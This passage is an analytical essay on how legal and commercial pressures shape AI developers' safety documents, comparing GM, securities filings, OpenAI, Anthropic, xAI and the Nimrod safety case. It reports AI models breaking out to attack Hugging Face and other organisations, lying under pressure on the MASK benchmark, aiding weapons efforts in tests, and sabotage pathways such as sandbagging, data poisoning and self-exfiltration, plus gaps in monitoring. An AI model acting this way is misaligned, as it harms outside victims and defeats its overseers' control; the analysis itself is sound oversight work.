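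| The fix won't be ready before release. | The company released a product with a known fault. | We continually improve our safeguards. | Whether the fault is still there |

The lawyer has good reason to worry. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents, and a dated note about a fault helps prove that the company knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. The three published sentences are true, but a company that had only imagined the fault would publish the same ones. Suppose one company in five knows of such a fault. If all of those companies print the warning, and nine in ten of the others do too, a reader who sees it should raise her estimate that the company knows of the fault from 20% to only about 22%.

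A hedge can be useful to an engineer if it explains what the doubt is about. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a coding model as highly capable at hacking but admitted that it had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI explained that the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks, which was necessary but not sufficient to establish that capability. The hedges in the table are worse because they no longer include the evidence.

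### General Motors' list of words

General Motors went through similar steps. For years it sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags could stop working. GM took about a decade to recall the cars, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM's board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) found that staff avoided words likely to attract the regulator's attention. The clearest instance is a service bulletin from December 2005. According to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), a draft warned that the cars could "stall", but GM left the word out of the final version, which it sent to both its dealers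 and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Mechanics trying to explain a stalled engine needed that word, and GM removed it because a regulator would read the same bulletin. This is close to what Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

A 2008 GM training presentation listed 68 words to avoid, including "deathtrap" but also "safety" and "problem", according to Canadian Press' *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn't use*. It also suggested replacements. According to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*, these included "issue, condition, matter" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect".

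Some of GM's advice was good. CNNMoney's *"Deathtrap," "widowmaker," "rolling sarcophagus"* (2014) reproduces a sentence that GM recommended, about windshield wipers that ran for 3 to 4 seconds and then quit for 7 to 8 minutes. An engineer would learn far more from that than from "unbelievable engineering screw-up", one of the phrases GM discouraged. But while GM's rules let engineers record what they observed, they discouraged them from writing down what they thought of it. Somebody has to decide whether intermittent wipers are a nuisance or a danger, and an engineer who avoids the words "safety" and "defect" has a hard time recording that decision. "Defect" also has legal force, because a carmaker that finds a safety-related defect has five working days to tell the regulator.

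It's less clear how much harm the wording did. The presentation came three years after the bulletin, so it can't have caused that omission. Valukas traced much of the delay to engineers who classed the stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they didn't realize that a switch in the wrong position would disable the airbags. Softer language may have helped that mistake persist, but it didn't cause it. Some employees also told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. None could name a lawyer who had said so, which suggests that fear of litigation can change what people write even without an instruction.

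The caution did not protect GM either. In a May 2014 consent order with the regulator, GM agreed to change how it reviewed safety issues and to pay $35 million, then the legal maximum, for failing to report the defect in time. The government also released the training presentation, and journalists wrote about it. Valukas's report became public within days, even though it was marked as attorney-client privileged on the cover.

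### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The closest parallel in AI concerns a promise rather than a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, though no American law required it to have one. A table in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capability thresholds for each dangerous ability, the harm that might follow and the safeguards OpenAI would need. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws. One safeguard, stated in a single line, requires protection "against misalignment" that meets the High standard whenever OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model works against what its developer intended, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

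That line has no condition about how independently the model can work, but the neighboring column, on harms, mentions one. There OpenAI warned that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy meant the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without human direction.

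GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realized its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when a model had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

In the same part of the card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks for coding agents. It also admits that it had been monitoring its own staff's use of the model only asynchronously, so the monitor reviewed the model's actions afterward and couldn't stop them in time. OpenAI concedes that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it has to show that its safeguards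 work.

Another passage in the card is relevant to autonomy, though OpenAI did not make the connection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed the model making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Government experts were running the tests, so this doesn't prove that the model could have kept going alone, but an engineer would still want to see it weighed alongside the proxies.

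Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January. Nolan (2026) reported the exchange in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI had released a High model without the safeguards its framework required, could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the proxy tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

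Other readers mostly agreed with Calvin. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler as finding the wording clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more useful evidence because it dates from April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in the answer. It lists misalignment safeguards among the things that High cyber capability triggers, with the qualifier "probably".

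The critics have the better reading of the line itself. OpenAI can fairly argue that the line's purpose supports its own reading, since the table describes the danger from a misaligned model only in combination with autonomy. But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as a claim OpenAI might make when arguing that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should demonstrate weak autonomy in a Safeguards Report rather than use it as a reason not to write one. Such a report has to cover how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and any notable limitations, whereas the published card deals with autonomy in a few sentences.

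No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026. When Nolan asked in February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The text that binds OpenAI did change. On 28 May 2026 the company announced a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's section on safety mitigations has no counterpart to the disputed line. In that section OpenAI promises to implement "appropriate" mitigations and to tailor them "as appropriate", and the word appears four times in two paragraphs. The framework also calls its risk levels for loss of control "exploratory", except those for self-improving AI. A prosecutor would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had violated this text, and an engineer can no longer learn from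 it which safeguard goes with which ability.

The order of events fits the theory that legal exposure turns definite promises into conditional ones, but doesn't prove it. The new document also serves as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice, so OpenAI may have needed something like it anyway. The older framework is still in use, and OpenAI describes it as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

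The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, now described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the models had worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy. But these models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behavior is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had misjudged the earlier model.

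Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought they had on a plain reading, but conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One way to reach Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the flaws used against Hugging Face covered that range. OpenAI did not answer the question at the time, but promised a technical report. It had already carried the phrase "of all severity levels" into the new legal framework.

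OpenAI has since built the kind of safeguard it said it lacked in February. For a later model, Astra, OpenAI reports that it monitors every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing, and that the monitors can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity. In August it also asked California to legally require monitoring during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The break-in is a likelier cause of these steps than the argument over wording. Still, the gap OpenAI admitted in the card was real, and an engineer at another company who read that page in February could have checked her own monitoring for it.

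### What happened to developers who disclosed

The Midas Project built part of its case on OpenAI's own admissions. Gallagher cites the page of the card where OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. If OpenAI had left out the note, the sentence about asynchronous monitoring, and the one about proxy tests, the group could still have complained about the missing safeguards, but it would have had much less to quote.

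Disclosing an incident has drawn scrutiny from officials as well as critics. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They demanded that it preserve all relevant documents and stop the testing until it could show that such tests were safe.

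The announcement also shows how an official can retell an engineering account. It says OpenAI "released" an experimental model that, according to the coalition, lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI describes a test in which the hacking filters were deliberately turned off, because leaving them on would have made it worthless as a measure of hacking ability. The attorneys general may well be right that the precautions were inadequate, but a company lawyer who reads the press release will hesitate to let engineers explain which safeguards they disabled for the next test.

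Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic then voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

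Candor is at most part of the reason for the Commission's actions. The hacks had outside victims, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI identified its own models as the intruder. Silence might have been much worse for OpenAI if someone else had linked its models to the intrusion. The Commission also sent its first requests to developers of the most advanced models around the world, and the voluntary documents may have caused trouble by revealing too little. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research despite the AI Act's research exemption, though some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far.

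Other companies will notice who is in trouble. The reported plans concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed their cases first, and not Meta or Google, whose similar cases became public later in the summer. Timing may explain the difference, but a company deciding whether to publish its next mishap won't necessarily wait to find out.

Reassuring statements can expose a company to as much legal risk as frank ones. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by contradicting a statement from OpenAI's web page on parental controls. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) summarizes the allegations as deceptive practices and disregard of safety warnings. A lawyer who considered only the deception allegation would tell the company to promise less. The allegation of disregarded warnings is a harder problem, because a state can prove it most easily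 from records in which employees described a danger frankly.

None of these cases has yet led to a penalty. So far, the more certain result of candor is a bad headline. In a February 2026 report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic wrote that two of them had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons and other "heinous crimes" in small ways during tests. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) put the phrase in its title, though the article also gave Anthropic's view that the risk was low but not negligible. Anthropic could probably have avoided the headline by writing "undesirable outputs in some settings", but that wording would not have told engineers what the models did.

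### Risk factors in company filings

For decades, American public companies have written about their own hazards under threat of lawsuits. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most of them to include a "risk factors" section in their annual reports. Researchers can compare thousands of these sections with what later happened to the companies' shares, but nobody can yet do this with system cards.

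In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median length of annual reports grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They used software to sort the text into 150 topics by which words tend to occur together, and three topics accounted for virtually all of the growth: fair value, internal controls and risk factors. The reports also became more repetitive and less specific, with more boilerplate. Most of the extra length came from new accounting and SEC requirements, so the study is better evidence about the effects of mandatory disclosure than about the effects of fear of lawsuits.

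Readers lose useful information when text is less specific. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, in each risk-factor section, then divided the total by the section's length. Share prices reacted more strongly to filings with higher scores, and analysts were better able to assess the company's risk. The measure is crude, since a system card that listed forty benchmarks without explaining any of them would score very well. Companies also choose how specific to be, so those that disclose more specific information may differ from the rest in other ways.

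These sections still contained information despite the boilerplate. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, counted words associated with different types of risk. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the types that affected them most. Investors appeared to use the information, because measures of risk based on share prices moved with the disclosures. A reader may therefore still learn from a vague warning which subjects worry a company, even if she can't learn whether anything has gone wrong.

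*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory of defensive writing. It compares companies at high and low risk of shareholder lawsuits, before and after the 2005 rule made risk-factor disclosure mandatory. Before the rule, the high-risk companies listed more risk factors, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Their disclosures were also more informative to investors. After the rule took effect, the low-risk companies caught up and the difference in informativeness disappeared.

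Legal exposure made these companies write more and better, while at GM it made engineers write less. This is probably because shareholders usually sue over a danger that the company failed to mention, whereas in a product liability case an internal warning helps the injured person show that the company knew of the danger. A 1995 law also protects many forecasts from shareholder lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, so a specific warning has legal value. AI developers face both kinds of lawsuit, and SB 53's good-faith exemption gives no extra protection to a company that describes a hazard precisely.

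Securities law also addresses the problem in the invented example, where readers can't tell a known fault from a theoretical one. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges over its risk factors, which warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data. According to the SEC, Facebook had known since 2015 that a developer had already done so, but kept the hypothetical wording for more than two years. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charges. The case gives a company's lawyers a reason to ask whether "may" should be "did", which usually helps the engineer.

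Anthropic filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, so it now has to write for investors too. Sabotage of the company's own work by a model is one hazard that matters to both investors and engineers. Anthropic's risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 divides this hazard into eight pathways. In one, a model deliberately does poor safety research. In others, it hides weaknesses in code for later models to use, poisons their training data, or copies itself out of the company and operates on its own. An engineer can ask what would stop each pathway.

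Under the SEC's rules for risk factors, a company must put each material risk under its own heading and explain concisely how it affects the business or the shares. The rules discourage generic risks, but they don't require the company to say how a model would carry out the sabotage or which safeguard is the weakest. One paragraph could cover all eight pathways for an investor by warning that models may act in unintended ways and that the company could lose customers and face lawsuits as a result, but it wouldn't show an engineer where to start.

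Investors need some information that the risk report leaves out. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic narrowed the report's account of misalignment to the most catastrophic outcomes. A model that quietly damaged customers' code might fall outside that account and still be a material risk to the business. If a model had already done this, the Facebook case suggests that warning investors it "may" happen could mislead them.

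## How costly consequences bend a document's conclusion

Lawyers can soften a sentence about a hazard without changing what the company does next. But a conclusion that a model has crossed a capability threshold may require the company to build expensive safeguards or stop work on the model. A report that only describes risk has no such effect, so the company can still release the model immediately after reporting that the risk is high.

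### The price of a declaration

Suppose a company's tests leave it unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold. Missing a real crossing would cost the company 400 in accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. Declaring a crossing would cost it 10 if the consequence is extra monitoring, or 100 if it is a long pause. A company minimizing its expected costs declares a crossing only if 400 times the probability of a crossing exceeds the cost of declaring one.

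| Cost of declaring | Company declares a crossing if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 25% |

If the company puts the probability of a crossing at 15% and a missed crossing would do 400 in harm, staying silent has an expected loss of 60. The company will then declare a crossing if declaring it costs 10 but not if it costs 100, even though the model, the tests and the estimate are the same. A reader who sees "threshold not crossed" can't tell whether the risk was low or the response was expensive. If outsiders bear half the harm, the company counts only 200 of the 400, and the probabilities above which it declares a crossing double from 2.5% and 25% to 5% and 50%.

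It can be sensible to demand more evidence before a more drastic step. A mayor should want better evidence before evacuating a city than before issuing a warning. But a declaration both reports the evidence and triggers the response, so what the company reports depends partly on how drastic the response would be. A descriptive report can give a figure, such as 15%, and leave the decision to someone else.

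The temptation is greater when the framework fixes the cutoff in advance. Suppose its writers expected cheap safeguards and required a declaration whenever the probability was above 2.5%, but the safeguards turn out to cost 100. At a probability of 15%, the company has to declare, yet it would be 40 better off if it didn't. To stay silent without breaking its rule, it has to persuade itself that the probability is below 2.5%. Clear test results would prevent this, but if they are ambiguous, a few judgment calls might be enough.

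### Pressure inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to work this way. It paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It let Anthropic deploy a model if the model was far enough below the next threshold or if the safeguards for that threshold were in place. Otherwise, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly make it harder for people to get help with chemical and biological weapons or to steal the model. Anthropic (2026) says it was not certain its models had passed the threshold but took precautions anyway, and that the burden was reasonable. The next levels were far more demanding. They would probably have required protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic cites RAND's description of the strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Declaring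 that a model had reached that level could have meant a pause of years.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, led a rewrite of the policy that took effect in February 2026. In an account of the change that Gallagher quotes, he described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, and similar pressure to declare that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He argued that declaring that a threshold had been crossed could have badly damaged the company with little benefit to the public, because competitors would have carried on. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result of the pressure.

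Karnofsky was arguing for the new policy, and saying that the old one distorted judgment helps his case. But this is also awkward for a company's employee to admit, which makes it more credible. His assurance that no unreasonable calls resulted is harder to rely on, even if he is sincere. When the evidence is ambiguous, a reasonable person could decide either way, so pressure could push every close call in the same direction without making any of them unreasonable. An outsider would have to look at the whole series of close calls to detect this, and Anthropic has had too few to show a pattern. It took the cautious side on ASL-3, where the consequences of caution were manageable. In February 2026 it took the less cautious side on a threshold for automated AI research, while conceding that ruling out a crossing required more subjective assessments than it would like.

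### Reports without automatic consequences

Version 3.0 of the policy removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but turned many of the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and to produce a risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic has to state how large the risk is, whether high or low, but doesn't have to show that it has met a standard.

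Karnofsky argued that such reports are easier to write honestly. He thought that under the old policy, their writers would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the requirement. He also claimed that a report can change decisions without an automatic trigger. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff later proposed changing a safeguard or exempting a customer from it, colleagues often pointed out that the next update would have to explain the change. This is the kind of evidence that would show a document affecting safety, though it rests on one insider's recollection.

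Automatic consequences had also done some good. Karnofsky believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. That work required many teams to cooperate, and the policy gave them a reason to. He concluded that a binding target works when it is ambitious but achievable, and that the higher levels weren't achievable. Dropping the pause therefore removed an incentive to do the safety work, along with the incentive to slant the conclusions.

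*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, sets out three options for a company that can't meet its own requirements alone. It could keep the promise and pause, which in Anthropic's view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause, found in a footnote of the old policy, for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. Relying on that clause would tempt the company to argue that its model added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which Williams and Freund preferred.

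They had started out more negative, and several of their concerns remained. They thought that without the promise, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report that admits to such a risk while defending the release would not alarm people the way a pause would. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic would still largely be grading itself, since the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

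Mowshowitz was much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He considered the lack of any gate before deployment the most important gap. The policy often asks for a "strong argument" that a danger is under control, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He pointed out that a company can always convince itself if the stakes are high enough. The old levels were supposed to constrain Anthropic, or at least force it to admit that it had broken its word.

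Even so, Mowshowitz accepted that reports with no power to block a release are more likely to be honest and complete. He thought their value depends on whether anyone with power over releases relies on them. He also endorsed another critic's argument against the policy, which draws on Karnofsky's account. If a company can't trust itself to measure a capability accurately when the result might force it to pause, the critic argued, then voluntary self-governance has failed. This is a fair objection to leaving the release decision with the company, but a weaker objection to the reports, because regulators and outside engineers need accurate measurements whoever makes that decision.

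The new policy still attaches some consequences to conclusions. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the risk report. Admitting this reason therefore requires two approvals rather than a pause. By the calculation, such a small consequence shouldn't distort the report much, and the approvals give someone outside the team a reason to read it.

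Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, focused more on companies' commitments than on the honesty of their reports. She argued that the commitments "seem to give way" whenever they conflict with releasing a model, and blamed a system in which companies write the rules and judge their own compliance. One of her examples was OpenAI's reading of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Another was Google, which promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

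Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. It later said that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. Her inference is plausible but unproven. Even if she is wrong, a score nearly three times as high looks like a material increase in performance, and outside readers had no published evaluation that reflected it.

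Gallagher would keep the consequences and have an independent body write the standards. An outside evaluator who loses no money from a pause has less reason to find a model below the threshold, though one who wants to be hired again still has some. A company could adopt both Karnofsky's remedy, which reduces what it loses by reaching an honest conclusion, and Gallagher's, which makes someone else responsible for the standards.

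### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Anthropic's thresholds required judgment, but xAI set one that required only a score on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation that rewards lying, ask separately what it believes, and count a lie when it contradicts a belief it holds consistently. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) listed a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2" among its criteria for deploying a model. Its main model at the time, Grok 4, had a dishonesty rate of 43%.

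| Card | Model | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified test |

Six days after setting the limit, xAI published the card for a model that far exceeded it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports the 71.9% and suggests it arose because safety training had taught the model to answer every request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. The card says the result raises no serious concerns because the model is meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. But it acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat, and it never mentions the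 limit. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model may be more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is harder to explain, because that model wasn't only for coding. Without reasoning, it exceeded the limit by 13 points. xAI found that a short instruction to be truthful reduced the rate to 54% without reasoning and 21% with it. In one passage the card says that xAI implemented this measure, but a later passage says that the deployed instructions did not tell the model to avoid deception. The framework had said that xAI directly instructs its models not to deceive users.

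xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports scores that were just within the limit but worse than Grok 4's. With 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about three points, so the model's underlying rate could still have been 50% or higher. A company could get such a score by chance, or by testing several versions and releasing one that passed.

By this calculation, a company would avoid a conclusion whose consequences it doesn't want, but xAI published the unwelcome number and released the model anyway. A precise threshold leaves little room to shade the result, so a company can avoid the consequences only by ignoring the threshold or changing it. Engineers still learned that the model often lied and why xAI thought it did, and a regulator would have learned that the threshold hadn't stopped the release.

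xAI (2025) kept its limit based on MASK in the framework it wrote for California's law in December 2025, even though breaking the limit could lead to a fine from January 2026. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 has no limit based on MASK and no other numerical threshold. In it, xAI refers to risk tiers without giving their boundaries and says that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

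All this could have innocent explanations. xAI may have intended the limit for general assistants and worded it carelessly. The August framework also allowed that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark. No American law enforced the framework in 2025. By the time xAI dropped the limit, the company had little apparent need to escape it, because its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27%. The June framework uses the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice, so xAI may have rewritten it mainly for European regulators.

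The limit also wasn't very good. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. xAI evidently found problems with the test or its own use of it, since its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 uses a version called "MASK-Rectified" and lists corrected MASK results among its revisions. xAI was still reporting a measure of dishonesty in August 2026, after the measure had stopped limiting releases.

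xAI's internal records could help separate these explanations. If someone exempted coding models in writing before seeing the 71.9%, the exemption was probably a matter of principle. If the exemption came afterward, it looks more like an excuse. The scores of every Grok 4.1 version that xAI tested would show whether it kept trying until one passed. Outsiders would also want Grok 4.20's score on the original MASK, since the modified test may account for some of the improvement. And if xAI has numerical boundaries for its risk tiers and shows them to the AI Office, it has only hidden its thresholds from the public.

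### Anthropic's reworded thresholds

A company can also avoid declaring a crossing by redefining the threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning those that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Until May 2026, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The test is now whether it could "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification.

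The new test is harder to meet, because a model could help a team significantly without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. Calling the change a "clarification" is accurate only if Anthropic had always applied the old wording in this narrower sense.

In the policy's public change log, Anthropic (2026) says that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That is a reasonable aim, because the old wording could have produced alarms that meant little. Even a good textbook might significantly help a weapons team, and almost any capable model would eventually count. If such a team mainly lacks rare expertise, it is better to ask whether a model can supply that expertise. Anthropic also publishes marked-up versions of most revisions, so this one is easy to find.

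The change took effect on 26 May, two days before Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The timing is suspicious but proves little. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of its most capable model, so the old wording was more likely to cause problems for that stronger model than for Opus 4.8.

The mildness of the required response is evidence against the suspicion that consequences shaped the conclusion. Under version 3.0, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, reaching this threshold required Anthropic to keep its ASL-3 protections and draft policy recommendations, which is far less demanding than a pause. But Anthropic also recommends that, at this threshold, the whole industry have security strong enough to resist theft by governments, and it has not committed to reaching that standard alone. Declaring the threshold reached would therefore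 have meant announcing a dangerous capability while explaining why its own security fell short of its advice.

Other revisions have made things easier for Anthropic. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, the same month it first activated ASL-3. In February 2026 it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed that threshold and left only a much higher one, for AI that doubles the rate of progress. In April Anthropic specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Overall progress is probably harder to double, because it also depends on computing power.

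Each of these changes has a plausible defense. Anthropic had committed to writing sabotage reports before it removed the entry-level threshold, so it was already doing much of the work that crossing it would have required. Karnofsky had also been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, long before the model that caused the difficulty. Not every revision loosened the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programs, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews.

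A fairly simple experiment could test the claim that the weapons revision was a clarification. Anthropic could give its existing test results to independent biologists, have half of them apply the old wording and half the new, and tell neither group about the other. If the groups disagree about any existing model, the change was substantive. Dated drafts would show whether Anthropic proposed the new wording before or after seeing the results for its strongest model. Outsiders can also watch for a second revision in the same direction as models approach the capability the new wording describes, which would be hard to explain as clarification.

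## How safety cases and risk registers became paperwork in older industries

Anthropic's staff felt pressure over capability thresholds because one possible conclusion would have been very expensive. A safety document can also lose its value when nobody involved expects it to reach an unwelcome conclusion. This is an old problem in British industry, where regulators have required safety cases from nuclear plants since the 1960s and later extended the requirement to oil platforms, railways and the armed forces. The best-documented failure of a safety case concerns a military aircraft.

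### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230 was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet jet airliner. It was the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and exploded. Enemy fire was not involved. All 14 people on board died, Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War.

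*The Nimrod Review* (2009) presents the findings of Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a compartment beside one of the tanks, where it met a duct carrying very hot air. The manufacturer had created the danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The crew couldn't reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression.

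Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

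BAE's staff gave the hazard a number, H73, but never assessed it properly. They left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, they left 40% "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said the team and BAE had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable".

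In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still unfinished, so the project team could have reassessed hazard H73 with the new evidence.

He blamed the failure mainly on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because much of it came from younger aircraft with a lighter workload. The RAF had used its Nimrods much more heavily since the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Money and attention were also short. *The Nimrod Review* describes a defence logistics organization under heavy pressure to cut its costs by 20%, and a 1998 report that warned of low staffing and declining experience.

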